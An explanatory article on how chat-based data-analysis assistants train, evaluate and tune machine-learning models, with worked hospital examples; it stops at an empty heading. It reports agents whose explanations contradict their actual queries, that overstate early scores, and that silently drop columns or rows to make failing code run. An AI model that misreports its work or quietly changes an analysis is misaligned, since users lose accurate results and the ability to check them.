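# How ChatGPT and similar data-analysis assistants guide users through training and tuning machine-learning models

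## What are data-analysis assistants, and what does training a model involve?

A data-analysis assistant is a chatbot that writes and runs code on the user's data and explains the results in plain language. ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot have their own versions. The user uploads a file, usually a spreadsheet or a CSV (a plain-text table with commas between the columns), and types a request. Users often ask for a total or a chart, but they can also ask for a prediction, such as which customers will cancel, what a house will sell for, or which patients will be back in hospital within a month. To make a prediction, the assistant has to train a machine-learning model, which means fitting a formula or a set of rules to past cases with known outcomes so that the model can estimate the outcomes of new ones.

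Until recently, training a model was work for people who could program, but the makers of these assistants now offer it to everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis*, users need not be data scientists to run regressions or time-series analyses, and can ask ChatGPT which technique to use. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* suggests uploading a CSV and asking for "a machine learning model to predict a particular outcome". Claude then trains the model and reports what it did and how good the result is, often for a user who could neither build nor evaluate the model themselves.

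### The code-execution loop

A data-analysis assistant combines a language model, which produces text, including code, with a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where that code runs.

Suppose someone uploads a file of hospital patients and asks which of them are likely to return. The language model typically starts by writing a few lines of Python, a programming language, to open the file and print the column names and first rows. The sandbox runs the code and sends the output back into the conversation. The language model then uses that output to write the next piece of code, perhaps a count of empty cells, and the sandbox runs that too. This continues through cleaning the data, training a model and scoring it, until the language model writes a reply to the user instead of more code.

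If the code fails, the error message also goes back to the language model as text, and the model tries again. It "can keep rewriting and running that code until it succeeds", according to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a guide for developers. ChatGPT runs its Python in what OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes as a stateful Jupyter notebook, a document made of pieces of code that share one memory. A model that the assistant trained three replies ago is therefore still available when the user asks about a new patient, as long as the sandbox has not expired.

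A Microsoft demonstration shows some of what the loop can repair. Song (2025), in *Analyst agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, gave the company's assistant two untidy files and a vague request for interesting connections between them. One was an Excel workbook with the useful numbers in the middle of the second sheet. The other had the file extension for tab-separated data but used commas. The assistant listed the sheets, found the numbers, noticed the commas and produced charts and observations. A reader commented on the post that the treatment of the GDP figures looked wrong, that a statistician should check it, and that the target users would not be able to spot such flaws. This is one comment, not an audit, but it points to a real limit of the loop, because a badly chosen calculation produces an ordinary-looking number rather than the error message that appears when a file will not open.

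By default, the user sees only the results, usually a few paragraphs, a chart and sometimes an interactive table. ChatGPT hides the code, but a Coursera guide from spring 2026 describes a "View analysis" button at the end of a reply that opens it for reading or copying. The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide tells users to select the button "when it appears", so not every reply has one. OpenAI advises users to review the generated code, the outputs and the assumptions before relying on a result, and to ask ChatGPT to show its method where the answer depends on one. This is sensible advice, but a large share of users cannot review the code because they do not know Python, which is why they need the assistant.

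Other companies make the code easier to see. Microsoft lets users of its Analyst agent watch the code as it runs. Google's Data Science Agent writes its code in a notebook on the user's screen. In the business version, the user clicks to accept each suggestion before it runs, according to Google Cloud's *Use the Data Science Agent*. Google wrote that guide for readers who already know how to code.

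### From Code Interpreter to the Data agent

OpenAI first offered the feature in March 2023, to people on a waiting list, as an experimental plugin called Code Interpreter. On 6 July 2023, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it began a week-long rollout to all subscribers of the paid Plus plan, who had to turn it on in their settings. By 28 August, the company had renamed it Advanced Data Analysis. Developers who build on OpenAI's models still buy a tool called Code Interpreter, while the app's help pages now use the term "data analysis".

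In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* announced that free users would get data analysis and file uploads, with a cap on messages. Shivam (2024), in *OpenAI makes ChatGPT-4o's advanced tools available to users in free tier*, reported that all free users had them by the end of the month. OpenAI also gave paying users tables and charts that they could click on and ask questions about. In *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI described these additions and said it hoped beginners would now perform in-depth analyses. From then on, data analysis was an ordinary part of the chat window. Users can attach a spreadsheet and ask a question, and ChatGPT runs code if it determines that the question needs it.

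The newest of these tools is the Data agent, which OpenAI launched on 10 September 2026 inside ChatGPT Work, the part of the product for office tasks such as making documents and spreadsheets. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) describes an agent that connects to a company's own databases, in systems such as Snowflake or Google BigQuery, instead of relying on an uploaded file, and uses the company's definitions of its business terms. The agent can access only the rows and columns that the connected account is permitted to see. The announcement opens with questions such as "why did sales slow down?" and gives most prominence to shared dashboards. The older loop, which starts from an uploaded file, is still better suited to training a predictive model.

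### Other products and the limits of their sandboxes

Anthropic gave Claude a comparable sandbox in September 2025, with little publicity. The programmer Simon Willison found a mention of data science halfway down a help article and recognised the feature as Anthropic's version of Code Interpreter.

Google offers two assistants, the Gemini app and the Data Science Agent. The Gemini app draws charts from spreadsheets. The Data Science Agent runs in Colab, Google's free service for running notebooks. *Data Science Agent in Colab* (Fine, Kolla and Soloducho, 2025) gives "Build and optimize prediction model" as a sample request. For a task with several steps, the agent first shows a plan, which the user can review before letting the agent proceed.

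Microsoft's Analyst comes with the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence that many employers buy. At its launch in March 2025, it ran on a specially trained version of OpenAI's o3-mini model. Microsoft tells users, "You don't have to be a data analyst". The allowance may be tight, since Northwestern University's *Analyst Agent in Microsoft 365 M365 Copilot FAQs* lists a limit of 25 queries per person per month across Analyst and a second agent for research.

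How much a sandbox can do depends on the size of file it accepts, its memory and processors, the time it allows and the packages it holds. Packages are ready-made code libraries. The standard one for machine learning on tables is scikit-learn, and an assistant without the right package has to choose another method. The apps' file limits come from OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* and Anthropic's help page. The most detailed account of a sandbox is Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, which covers the version for developers and not the Claude app, and Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers Colab. These were the published limits in late 2026:

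| Maker | Product | Data file | Computing and time | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT app | about 50 MB per CSV or spreadsheet; 3 uploads a day on the free plan | no figure | no downloads from the web |
| OpenAI | Code Interpreter for developers | no figure for tables | 1 to 64 GB of memory; expires after 20 idle minutes | no list |
| Anthropic | Claude app | 30 MB | limits exist, without figures | installs from approved sources on personal plans |
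| Anthropic | Code execution for developers | 5 GiB of disk space in all | 5 GiB of memory, one processor; 90 seconds per piece of code in one mode | pre-installed only, with scikit-learn |
| Google | Gemini app | 100 MB, up to 10 files per request | no figure | no list |
| Google | Colab | no figure | generally up to 12 hours; graphics processors, scarce on the free plan | users can install their own |

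Few people will have files too large to upload. A patient table with twenty short columns takes about 120 bytes per row, so a 50 MB file holds roughly 400,000 patients. However, OpenAI warns that a file can upload successfully and still be too large or too badly laid out for a complete analysis.

Computing time is the tighter constraint, at least for developers. Ninety seconds on a single processor is plenty to train one model on a few thousand rows. It may not be enough to train several hundred variants and keep the best, in which case the assistant has to try fewer variants or split up the work. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API*, written for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists a limit of only 30 seconds. Colab's documentation mentions graphics processors, the chips that make large neural networks practical, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their sandboxes do not.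 Graphics processors matter a lot for training on thousands of X-rays but less for a spreadsheet, because the usual methods for tables run well on ordinary processors.

### Training a model, with fifty patients

In this invented example, a hospital wants to predict, on the day it discharges a patient, whether that patient will return within 30 days. It has a file of 50 patients it has already sent home, with one row for each. Features are the columns the model uses to make its prediction, here the patient's age and number of admissions in the past year. The target is the column it predicts, here whether the patient returned within 30 days. Fifty rows are far too few for real use, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

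One simple model is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "more than two admissions last year?" and then "older than 70?". Training picks the questions that best separate the patients who returned from those who did not. Without a limit, it can keep adding questions until nearly every patient has a separate branch. The tree will then be right about almost all fifty patients, but one of its rules may be that 63-year-olds with a single admission come back, because one such patient did. Fitting accidents of the training data in this way is called overfitting, and it makes the model do worse on new data.

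The remedy is to hold back some patients' data when fitting the model. For example, 30 patients can go into a training set, which is used to fit the model, 10 into a validation set, which helps to choose between models, and 10 into a test set, which is used once to score the final choice. The test set is used only once because repeatedly changing the model after seeing its test score turns the test set, little by little, into a second validation set, and the score rises through luck.

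The tree's maximum depth, the largest number of questions it can apply in a row, is a hyperparameter, which is a setting chosen before training. Tuning means searching for the hyperparameters that give the best score on data not used for fitting. For example, one might train trees of depth 2, 4 and 8 on the 30 training patients and keep whichever scores best on the 10 validation patients.

A score based on only ten patients is unreliable, though. Cross-validation makes better use of a small file. The test set stays untouched, and the other 40 patients are split into five groups of eight. The model trains on four groups and is scored on the fifth, and the process repeats until each group has been used for scoring once. The average of the five scores depends less on which patients happened to land in which group. Each setting one tries now requires five rounds of training, so the time limits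 above start to matter.

Google Cloud lists the steps its agent can perform in roughly this order: split the data into three sets, train the model, optimise it on the validation set, and evaluate it on the test set. The list doesn't show whether an assistant performs every step when a user just asks for a prediction.

Now suppose the tuned model has given each of the 10 test patients a probability of returning.

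| Patient | Age | Admissions in past year | Model's probability | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 4 | 0.72 | yes |
| B | 77 | 3 | 0.55 | no |
| C | 69 | 2 | 0.41 | no |
| D | 74 | 1 | 0.34 | yes |
| E | 66 | 1 | 0.28 | no |
| F | 58 | 1 | 0.22 | no |
| G | 71 | 0 | 0.15 | no |
| H | 49 | 0 | 0.08 | no |
| I | 52 | 0 | 0.06 | no |
| J | 35 | 0 | 0.03 | no |

Only two of the ten patients came back. This is class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other, and it makes accuracy, the most familiar score, nearly useless. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is 80% accurate but identifies neither of the patients who came back.

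To turn probabilities into decisions, the hospital needs a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which a case is called positive. Software commonly uses 0.5 by default. At 0.5, the model flags A, a true case, and B, a false alarm, but misses D, the other true case. Sensitivity, the share of true cases the model catches, is 1 in 2, or 50%. Specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears, is 7 in 8, or 87.5%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.3, the model flags A, B, C and D. Sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 6 in 8, or 75%.

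Accuracy is 80% at both thresholds, the same as for the useless model. Which threshold is better depends on information that is not in the file, such as how much worse it is to miss a patient than to make a needless phone call.

Two other scores will come up again and again. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of the model's alarms that are correct (which practitioners call precision):

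F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Half of the alarms are correct at either threshold, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50 at a threshold of 0.5 and 2 × 0.5 × 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67 at 0.3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a model that raises an alarm for everyone gets a low F1 when returns are rare.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Two patients returned and eight did not, which makes 16 pairs. A ranks above all eight patients who did not return, and D ranks above six of them but below B and C, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. That looks much better than a sensitivity of 50%, though both numbers describe the same model on the same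 patients. An assistant that reports only one of them is therefore choosing for the user which result to show. With only two returning patients, a single different outcome could move the sensitivity by 50 percentage points, and switching metrics would not fix the problem of having so few cases.

These scores are reliable only if the test is fair. Data leakage makes it unfair by giving the model information in training or evaluation that it would not have in real use. Suppose the hospital's file had a column for the ward of the second stay, which staff fill in only for patients who come back. The model could use that column to be right about all ten test patients, but the column would still be blank when the next patient goes home.

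### What came before: AutoML

Automatic model-building, or AutoML, is older than chatbots. AutoML software searches over algorithms and hyperparameters, and free packages such as auto-sklearn were doing this in the mid-2010s. The user provides a table, names the target, picks a score to maximise and sets a time budget. The software trains many candidates, usually with cross-validation, and returns the best one or a ranked list.

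A conversational assistant takes over more of the job than AutoML does. With AutoML, somebody must first decide that the question is a prediction problem, which column is the target, and whether to maximise accuracy or AUROC. An assistant takes a one-sentence request and makes whichever of these choices the user left out. It can also merge two spreadsheets before training, explain afterwards what an AUROC is, and retrain the model without age if the user asks. If the sandbox has a suitable AutoML package, the assistant can write code that calls it to maximise AUROC.

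A data-analysis assistant is less consistent than an AutoML package. The package splits and scores the data with the same code for every user, so many people have a chance to notice a mistake in it. The assistant writes new code in each conversation. The same request on the same file can produce a three-way split one day and a two-way split the next, and the user may see only two slightly different scores.

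## What does the assistant do when asked to build a model?

In 2023, building a model with ChatGPT meant asking for each stage in turn. In *What Should Data Science Education Do with Large Language Models?*, Tu, Zou and colleagues (2023) gave it a public table of heart-disease patients, and it wrote and ran the code. Apart from confirmations such as "continue", they typed only nine short prompts, from "Do some data cleaning" to "Write a report for this project". In between, they asked for a model, then for "better models", then for an improvement to the best one.

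Newer assistants can carry out the same steps from one request. Towards Data Science's *I tested Google’s Data Science Agent in Colab* describes a session from March 2025 in which the user uploaded an insurance table and asked how the factors affected the premium. The agent proposed ten tasks, from loading the data to charting the results, and carried them out once the user agreed. In Google Cloud's 2026 tutorial *Use natural language to analyze data with the Data Science Agent*, the user writes a single prompt asking the business version of the same agent to explore liquor sales in Iowa and build a model that predicts them.

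| | ChatGPT, 2023 (heart disease) | Colab agent, 2025 (insurance) | Colab Enterprise agent, 2026 (liquor sales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the steps | the user, in nine prompts | the agent, in a ten-task plan | the agent, in an eight-step plan |
| Missing values | checked for them | filled them with the column's mean | planned to check for them |
| Split | training and test sets | a task in the plan | not in the plan |
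| Algorithms | logistic regression, then three others | linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting | one regression model |
| User's approval | short confirmations | once, for the plan | for the plan and for each piece of code |

Someone still has to make the same decisions along the way, and now it is usually the agent.

### Preparing the table

The assistant works out what each column holds from the column names and first rows, and often does this well. When Evkaya and de Carvalho uploaded a table of 98 houses in *Using ChatGPT for Data Science Analyses* (2024), ChatGPT described every column and supplied most of the units, which were missing from the file. Such descriptions are useful to people who cannot code, because anyone who knows the data can spot a wrong one.

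If the assistant misreads the data at this point, every later step can be wrong. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes three files of hourly measurements that had no header row. Standard code treated the first row of measurements as column names, and merging the files then produced a table 260 times too long, with no error message. A practitioner would compare the row counts before and after the merge. In *DataSage* (2025), an agent tried to join a sales table to a marketing table, but one stored its dates as text and the other as date values. No rows matched, and the agent concluded that the campaign had no impact.

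The assistant also has to settle on a target. The user named one in all three sessions, but not always precisely. The Iowa table records both gallons and dollars. The user asked for the top stores by gallons and then for a model of "liquor sales", and the assistant repeated that phrase in its plan without specifying the unit, so the user has to look for it in the code. If the target is dollars, a practitioner would probably keep gallons out of the features, since a store's volume isn't known until it has made its sales.

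The insurance user asked what affects the premium, which is a question about explanation, but the agent treated it largely as a prediction task. It showed its plan first and changed the plan when the user asked to explore the data before modelling. A statistician might have stopped at a simple regression, whose coefficients address the question more directly.

Many algorithms cannot handle empty cells, so the assistant must fill them or delete the rows or columns that contain them. The Colab agent filled them with each column's mean, which Towards Data Science criticised as a poor choice for very skewed data. If five customers earn 20,000, 30,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 380,000, their mean income is 100,000 and their median is 30,000, so filling a gap with the mean would give a sixth customer a higher income than four of the five. In the house data, ChatGPT's code for a grouping exercise filled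 in missing lot sizes with the median and dropped the column for homeowners' fees because too many values were missing. Comments in the code recorded both choices, but a user has to open the code to read them.

A practitioner would also ask why the cells are empty. If a hospital patient has no blood test result, the doctor may have seen no need for a test, which suggests a healthier patient. A common solution is to add a column that records whether the value was missing.

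Most algorithms also need categories, such as types of heating, converted to numbers. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 is quick, but a linear model will then treat type 3 as three times type 1. The Colab agent used one-hot encoding, which avoids this by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones. With the houses, ChatGPT didn't need to encode categories because it predicted price from five numeric columns: bedrooms, bathrooms, area, year built and lot size. It told the user which columns it would use, but the model could learn nothing from the heating, cooling or parking. This may have been sensible with only 98 houses, because each extra column increases the risk of overfitting.

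A model's categories can also differ from the researchers' without causing harm. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested language models on preparing survey data gathered over several rounds. The best model used the ethnicity labels from the earlier rounds, while the researchers had chosen broader ones from later rounds. All six regressions the researchers ran on the model's data still gave the same coefficients as those run on their own version.

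The split into training and test sets is harder for a user to check. Tu and colleagues report that ChatGPT split the data in two, compared several models by accuracy and continued with the best one. If it measured accuracy on the test set, as is usual with a two-way split, the test set was used to choose the model, so the winner's score was slightly too high. Google Cloud says its agent can make a three-way split, but the plan for the liquor data goes from preparation to training without mentioning a split. BigQuery ML, the database tool that trains the model in this tutorial, can hold rows back automatically, so the analysis may have included a split anyway.

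Practitioners also care about which rows go into the training set and which go into the test set. For a forecast, they train on earlier months and test on later ones. In a hospital file, a patient with three admissions may have three rows, and all three belong in the same set, or the test will include patients from the training data. The order of the steps matters too. Evkaya and de Carvalho reproduce neural-network code from ChatGPT that rescales the data for all the houses before splitting it, so the test houses influence the scaling. This is a form of data leakage, though its effect is usually small, and the code runs normally.

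### Choosing and fitting the algorithm

ChatGPT began the heart-disease task with logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. When Tu and colleagues asked for better models, it tried a random forest, gradient boosting and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. The Colab agent's three models for the insurance data also included a random forest and gradient boosting. For the house prices, ChatGPT compared several models and recommended a random forest.

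Both methods combine many decision trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the rows, using only a random subset of the columns. It then averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. If one tree has overfitted to an unusual patient, most of the others will not have done so and will outvote it.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and each new tree tries to correct the errors that remain:

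new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × new tree's correction

Suppose the average house costs $250,000 and one large house sold for $350,000. The model starts by predicting the average for every house, so it is $100,000 too low for this one. Large houses sell for about $80,000 more than average, so the first tree gives them a correction of that size. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model adds a tenth of that correction and predicts $258,000. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, including the $92,000 for this house, and the process often continues for hundreds of trees. The small steps make any one tree's mistake less likely to dominate.

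These methods suit ordinary tables because they need little preparation. *Identifying predictors of formal help-seeking for premenstrual symptoms* gives typical reasons for its choice of XGBoost, a gradient-boosting package. XGBoost can detect curved relationships and interactions between columns, and it copes with columns that are correlated or far from a bell curve. It also trains quickly. In *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), training an XGBoost model on 100,000 rows took 1.2 seconds on a low-end laptop, which would fit easily within even the stricter sandbox time limits.

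Many researchers also assume that tree-based models beat deep learning on tables, and *An Integrated Machine Learning Framework for Multi-Disease Prediction with Feature Selection* gives this as its reason for leaving deep learning out. Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, using data on 2,604 elderly patients with hip fractures. Among the models they built by hand to predict death within a year, gradient boosting reached an AUROC of 0.846 and a random forest 0.845, while two neural networks designed for tables reached 0.707 and 0.580. However, plain logistic regression scored 0.838, and with about 520 patients in the test set, the small gap between it and gradient boosting could easily be chance. A practitioner might therefore keep the logistic regression, because its weights are easier to explain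 to a doctor.

An assistant's choice of model can also depend on which packages are installed in its sandbox. When Evkaya and de Carvalho asked for a neural network, ChatGPT reported that TensorFlow was not installed and gave them code to run elsewhere. A neural network was a doubtful choice anyway for a dataset of 98 houses. They found that ChatGPT generally suggested reasonable starting points, but its selection of alternative models looked largely random.

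Fitting the model then takes about one line of code. The choice of hyperparameters is the easiest decision to miss, since they stay at the package's default values unless the assistant changes them. In 2023, users had to ask for tuning in a separate prompt, while the Colab agent's plan included it from the start.

### Scores, charts and suggestions

Assistants usually report a score without being asked, but they choose which one. For heart disease, ChatGPT compared its models by accuracy, which does not distinguish a missed patient from a false alarm. For house prices, it used R², the share of the variation in prices that the model accounts for. A model with an R² of 0 does no better than predicting the average price for every house. A model based on area alone scored 0.398. ChatGPT did not say how much price changed with area or whether the effect was statistically significant. A practitioner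 would probably add the typical error in dollars, which a house buyer can judge without knowing what R² is.

An assistant's comments can make a score sound better than it is. Marginally Interesting's *Coding Agents doing Science... not well* (2026), a first-hand account of data work with a coding agent, describes the agent as good at programming but too excited about every early result, such as an error rate of 5%. If positive cases are rare, a 5% error rate may be no better than always predicting "no".

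The assistant's explanation may not match its analysis either. Evkaya and de Carvalho asked ChatGPT about laptop prices and got a chart showing a correlation of 0.68 between price and memory, but the text of the reply gave it as 0.74. Users can catch this kind of mismatch without programming by comparing the two. They are less likely to catch the kind that *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes, in which trial accounts are excluded according to the agent's explanation but included in its database query.

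To explain a model, assistants typically draw a feature-importance chart, which ranks the columns by how much the model relies on them. ChatGPT drew one when Tu and colleagues asked it to interpret their best model. The Colab agent drew one too, but left off the feature names, which made the chart useless. When the user asked for labels, the agent only posted corrected code in the chat, so the user had to copy it into the notebook. Feature importance is not evidence of cause, which matters to a user who wants to know what affects an insurance premium.

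Finally, the assistant suggests what to do next. With the houses, ChatGPT often ended a reply by proposing another analysis and asking whether to proceed. This keeps beginners moving, but a user who keeps answering "yes" is in effect letting the assistant set the direction. When Evkaya and de Carvalho asked for a price analysis, ChatGPT suggested several charts and comparisons but no model. It recommended one only after they asked which type of modelling would suit the data.

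### When the code crashes

Tu and colleagues were impressed that ChatGPT could read an error message and correct its own code. In the insurance session, the Colab agent made two such corrections. Its first attempt at training failed because the features included a date column, which the algorithm could not use, so the agent deleted the column. The second attempt failed because some cells were empty, although the plan had included a cleaning step. The agent then filled every gap with its column's mean, and the code ran.

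Each repair also changed the analysis. Without the date, the model could not learn that premiums had risen over the years or varied by season. A practitioner would probably have converted the date into numbers, such as the year and the month. Dropping it was the agent's quickest way to remove the error, but an error message doesn't show whether a column matters.

The assistant can just as easily delete rows. For example, a hospital might have data on 50 patients, 10 of whom returned. Fifteen of the 50 had no blood test, and only one of those 15 came back. If training fails on the empty cells and the assistant deletes those 15 rows, the return rate in the data rises from 20% (10 of 50) to 26% (9 of 35), and the model will tend to overestimate the risk for healthier patients. It also can't make a prediction for a new patient without a blood test unless someone fills in the missing value.

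A repair that changes a column's type can do similar damage. Suppose the hospital protects its oldest patients' privacy by recording their age as "90+". Python then reads the whole column as text, and training fails. A common fix converts the column to numbers and blanks out anything that will not convert. If a later step fills the blanks with the average age, the oldest patients are recorded as 68.

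A timeout can also change what the assistant does. When tuning timed out in the heart-disease session, ChatGPT searched fewer combinations of hyperparameters. This was reasonable, but it meant the "best" settings were the best of a smaller group.

Whether the user learns about a repair depends on the product. Colab shows the failed attempts and the new code in the notebook, while ChatGPT hides its code by default. In Google Cloud's 2026 tutorial, the agent explains how it plans to fix a problem and waits for the user to accept the changed code. Google's *Supercharge your notebooks* describes fixes shown as a "diff", which displays the old and new code with the changes marked. These displays help people who can read code. Other users will see that a line has changed, but may not realise that the change removed 15 patients.

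*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that instructs the language model to preserve the purpose of the analysis when it repairs a database query. The system rejects any repaired query that uses different data sources, and it keeps both versions on record. This prevents an agent from quietly switching to another table, but a repair that drops rows from the same table could still pass this check.

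Users can also ask for a record of the changes. OpenAI's *Clean and prepare messy data*, written for its coding agent Codex, suggests a prompt that tells the agent to leave the original file unchanged and write a short note on the rows it changed, removed or could not clean confidently. The same request would make sense in ChatGPT. The note is the agent's own account, so it is worth comparing the number of rows before and after cleaning.

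### Doing, explaining or teaching

An assistant can guide a user by doing the whole task and reporting the result, by working step by step and explaining each step before going on, or by teaching the user to do the task.

Current products mostly do the task themselves and then report the results. Fine and colleagues told users of the Colab agent to describe their goal and then "Sit back". OpenAI's *How data science teams use ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes ChatGPT producing a first draft with charts, caveats and questions for reviewers, which the team then validates. The company's newer Data agent lets users examine the evidence behind each finding, but it also starts by producing an answer. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews a selection of data-analysis agents and finds that prominent research systems also concentrate on completing the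 requested task, with little documented support for working through the question with the user.

Google Cloud's tutorial is the clearest example of step-by-step work. The agent explains its reasoning for each piece of code before running it, so the user can object before a decision affects later steps. However, the tutorial is for data practitioners, who can judge a database query. Users without that skill need explanations good enough to let them decide without relying on the code, and they may start clicking "Accept" out of habit.

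Some evidence suggests that guided steps help people stay in control. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) compared a fully automatic assistant with one that gave visual guidance at each step, in two complex software applications. The guided version helped users learn the software, check what the automation had done and take over when it fell short. Full automation appealed to a few technical participants, but it often misjudged the task and left users with more to fix. The study did not involve training models, so its results may not fully apply here.

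Assistants usually teach only in a separate mode. *Introducing Learn Mode* (Shumway and LaPresta, 2026) announced a Colab setting, off by default, that gives step-by-step instructions and explains the concepts instead of writing the code. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* describes a similar mode in the Gemini app that asks users questions and checks their understanding. Researchers have also built tools for beginners in machine learning. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (Detjen, Finster and colleagues, 2026) presents one that guides users through the choices in a workflow but leaves them to assemble it.

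People can build a model with an assistant's help without learning how to build one. Bray (2024), in *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI*, had business students build a random forest with ChatGPT and test it on held-out data. They finished within 45 minutes of their first class, though most had never used the programming language R. Bray had planted missing values in the data so that the first attempt would fail, and the students carried out the repair loop by hand, pasting the error message back into ChatGPT. In another class, Bray showed students that they could copy a question into ChatGPT and run the resulting code without reading it. They solved 69 problems this way, while classmates working in Excel solved 26. For homework, Bray used customised versions of ChatGPT that guided students through the problems as a tutor would.

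## What does it do when asked to make the model better?

After getting a first score in the 2023 heart-disease session, Tu and colleagues typed "Use better models" and later "Use the best model and try to improve it". They didn't specify what counted as better or how long to keep trying, so ChatGPT decided both. It also chose which hyperparameters to tune and the range of values to search, then presented the best result as the final model.

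### The usual moves

Swapping the algorithm is the easiest option because it changes about one line of code, but the gain can be tiny. In the hip-fracture data described earlier, gradient boosting had an AUROC 0.008 higher than plain logistic regression.

The assistant can also build new features from the existing columns, such as the area per bedroom of a house or the number of days since a patient's last admission. Unlike ordinary AutoML software, a language model can use column names such as "last_admission" as clues to what the data means. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) reports that features written by language models seem to help most when the dataset is small or the column names are informative. A new column can leak the target, so a sudden jump in the score after this step is a reason to check for leakage.

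If one outcome is rare, the assistant may suggest resampling, which changes the mix of cases in the training data. One popular method, SMOTE, creates artificial patients by blending real patients from the rarer group with their nearest neighbours in that group. Shuchami and colleagues trained every hip-fracture model with and without SMOTE, and left the test patients unchanged. With SMOTE, logistic regression identified 76% of the deaths instead of 55%, but its AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.827 and its accuracy from 76.6% to 76.0%. The random forest improved on all three measures. For logistic regression, SMOTE had much the same effect as lowering the decision threshold, which would have been simpler. A user who asked for "better accuracy" might not know there was a choice, and could get a model that is less accurate but more useful, or the reverse.

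Ensembles combine several models, usually by averaging their predictions. Sergazinov and colleagues built theirs with a standard greedy method. They trained 100 models with random settings, then repeatedly added whichever one most reduced the validation error of the average. AutoGluon, an AutoML package that combines many types of model in this way, performed best across their 45 datasets. But an ensemble takes longer to run than a single model and is harder to explain to a doctor or a loan applicant.

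The assistant can also write code that automates the whole process with AutoML. Shuchami and colleagues gave ChatGPT's o3 model a detailed prompt asking for code that used TPOT, a package that searches over preprocessing steps, algorithms and hyperparameters together. They ran the code without changing it, and the resulting model had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.846 for the best model they had tuned by hand.

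When asked to improve a model, assistants spend much of their effort tuning hyperparameters, but the large gains often come from other changes. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave a Claude agent 12 hours and eight powerful graphics processors to improve published scientific models, then repeated the experiment with the agent restricted to tuning. Tuning alone did far worse on every benchmark. On Mars-Bench, the unrestricted agent replaced the pretrained network at the core of the model and scored 46.4 on the paper's measure, while the restricted agent scored 4.3. However, half of the 20 starting models had already been tuned by their creators, so tuning had less room to help than it would with a first model built from a user's spreadsheet.

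### Grid search, fit by fit

Grid search tries every combination from a list of settings. Suppose the assistant wants to tune a gradient-boosting model and considers 100, 300 or 500 trees, a depth of 2, 3, 4 or 6, and a learning rate of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations. With five-fold cross-validation, the search goes like this:

1. The code sets the test rows aside and divides the remaining rows into five equal parts, called folds.
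2. It takes the first combination (100 trees, depth 2, learning rate 0.01), trains a model on four folds and scores it on the fifth.
3. It does this four more times, so that each fold has a turn as the scoring fold, and averages the five scores.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other 35 combinations.
5. It picks the combination with the highest average and trains one last model with those settings on all five folds.

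The search takes 36 × 5 = 180 fits, plus the final fit. A fourth hyperparameter with four values would raise the 180 to 720.

If each fit takes 1.2 seconds, as in the laptop test mentioned earlier, 180 fits take 216 seconds. One mode of Anthropic's tool for developers has a 90-second limit, which allows only 75 fits, or 15 of the 36 combinations. To stay within the limit, the assistant could shrink the grid to two numbers of trees, three depths and two learning rates. That makes 12 combinations and 60 fits, which take 72 seconds. Using three folds instead of five with all 36 combinations would still take 130 seconds, and the scores would be less reliable. The assistant could also tune on a sample of the rows or split the search into several pieces of code.

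After a cut like this, users who can't read code can still ask which values the assistant tried and which one worked best. If the best result came from a depth of 6, and 6 was the largest depth tried, a larger depth may work better.

### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

Random search draws each setting at random from a range and stops after a fixed number of draws, so it is easy to keep within a time limit. It also often uses the time better than a grid. The grid above uses 180 fits to test only three learning rates, whereas 36 random draws would test 36 different ones. If the learning rate matters a lot and the number of trees hardly at all, random search gives much more information from the same number of fits.

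Bayesian optimisation uses the scores from past trials to choose which settings to try next. A common version is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which the free package Optuna provides. TPE divides the past trials into a good group and a bad group, estimates which settings are typical of each, and proposes settings that are much more typical of the good group. It needs some trials to learn from, so Optuna chooses the settings for the first ten at random by default. If an assistant runs only eight trials with that default, it is doing a random search.

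### Language models as tuners

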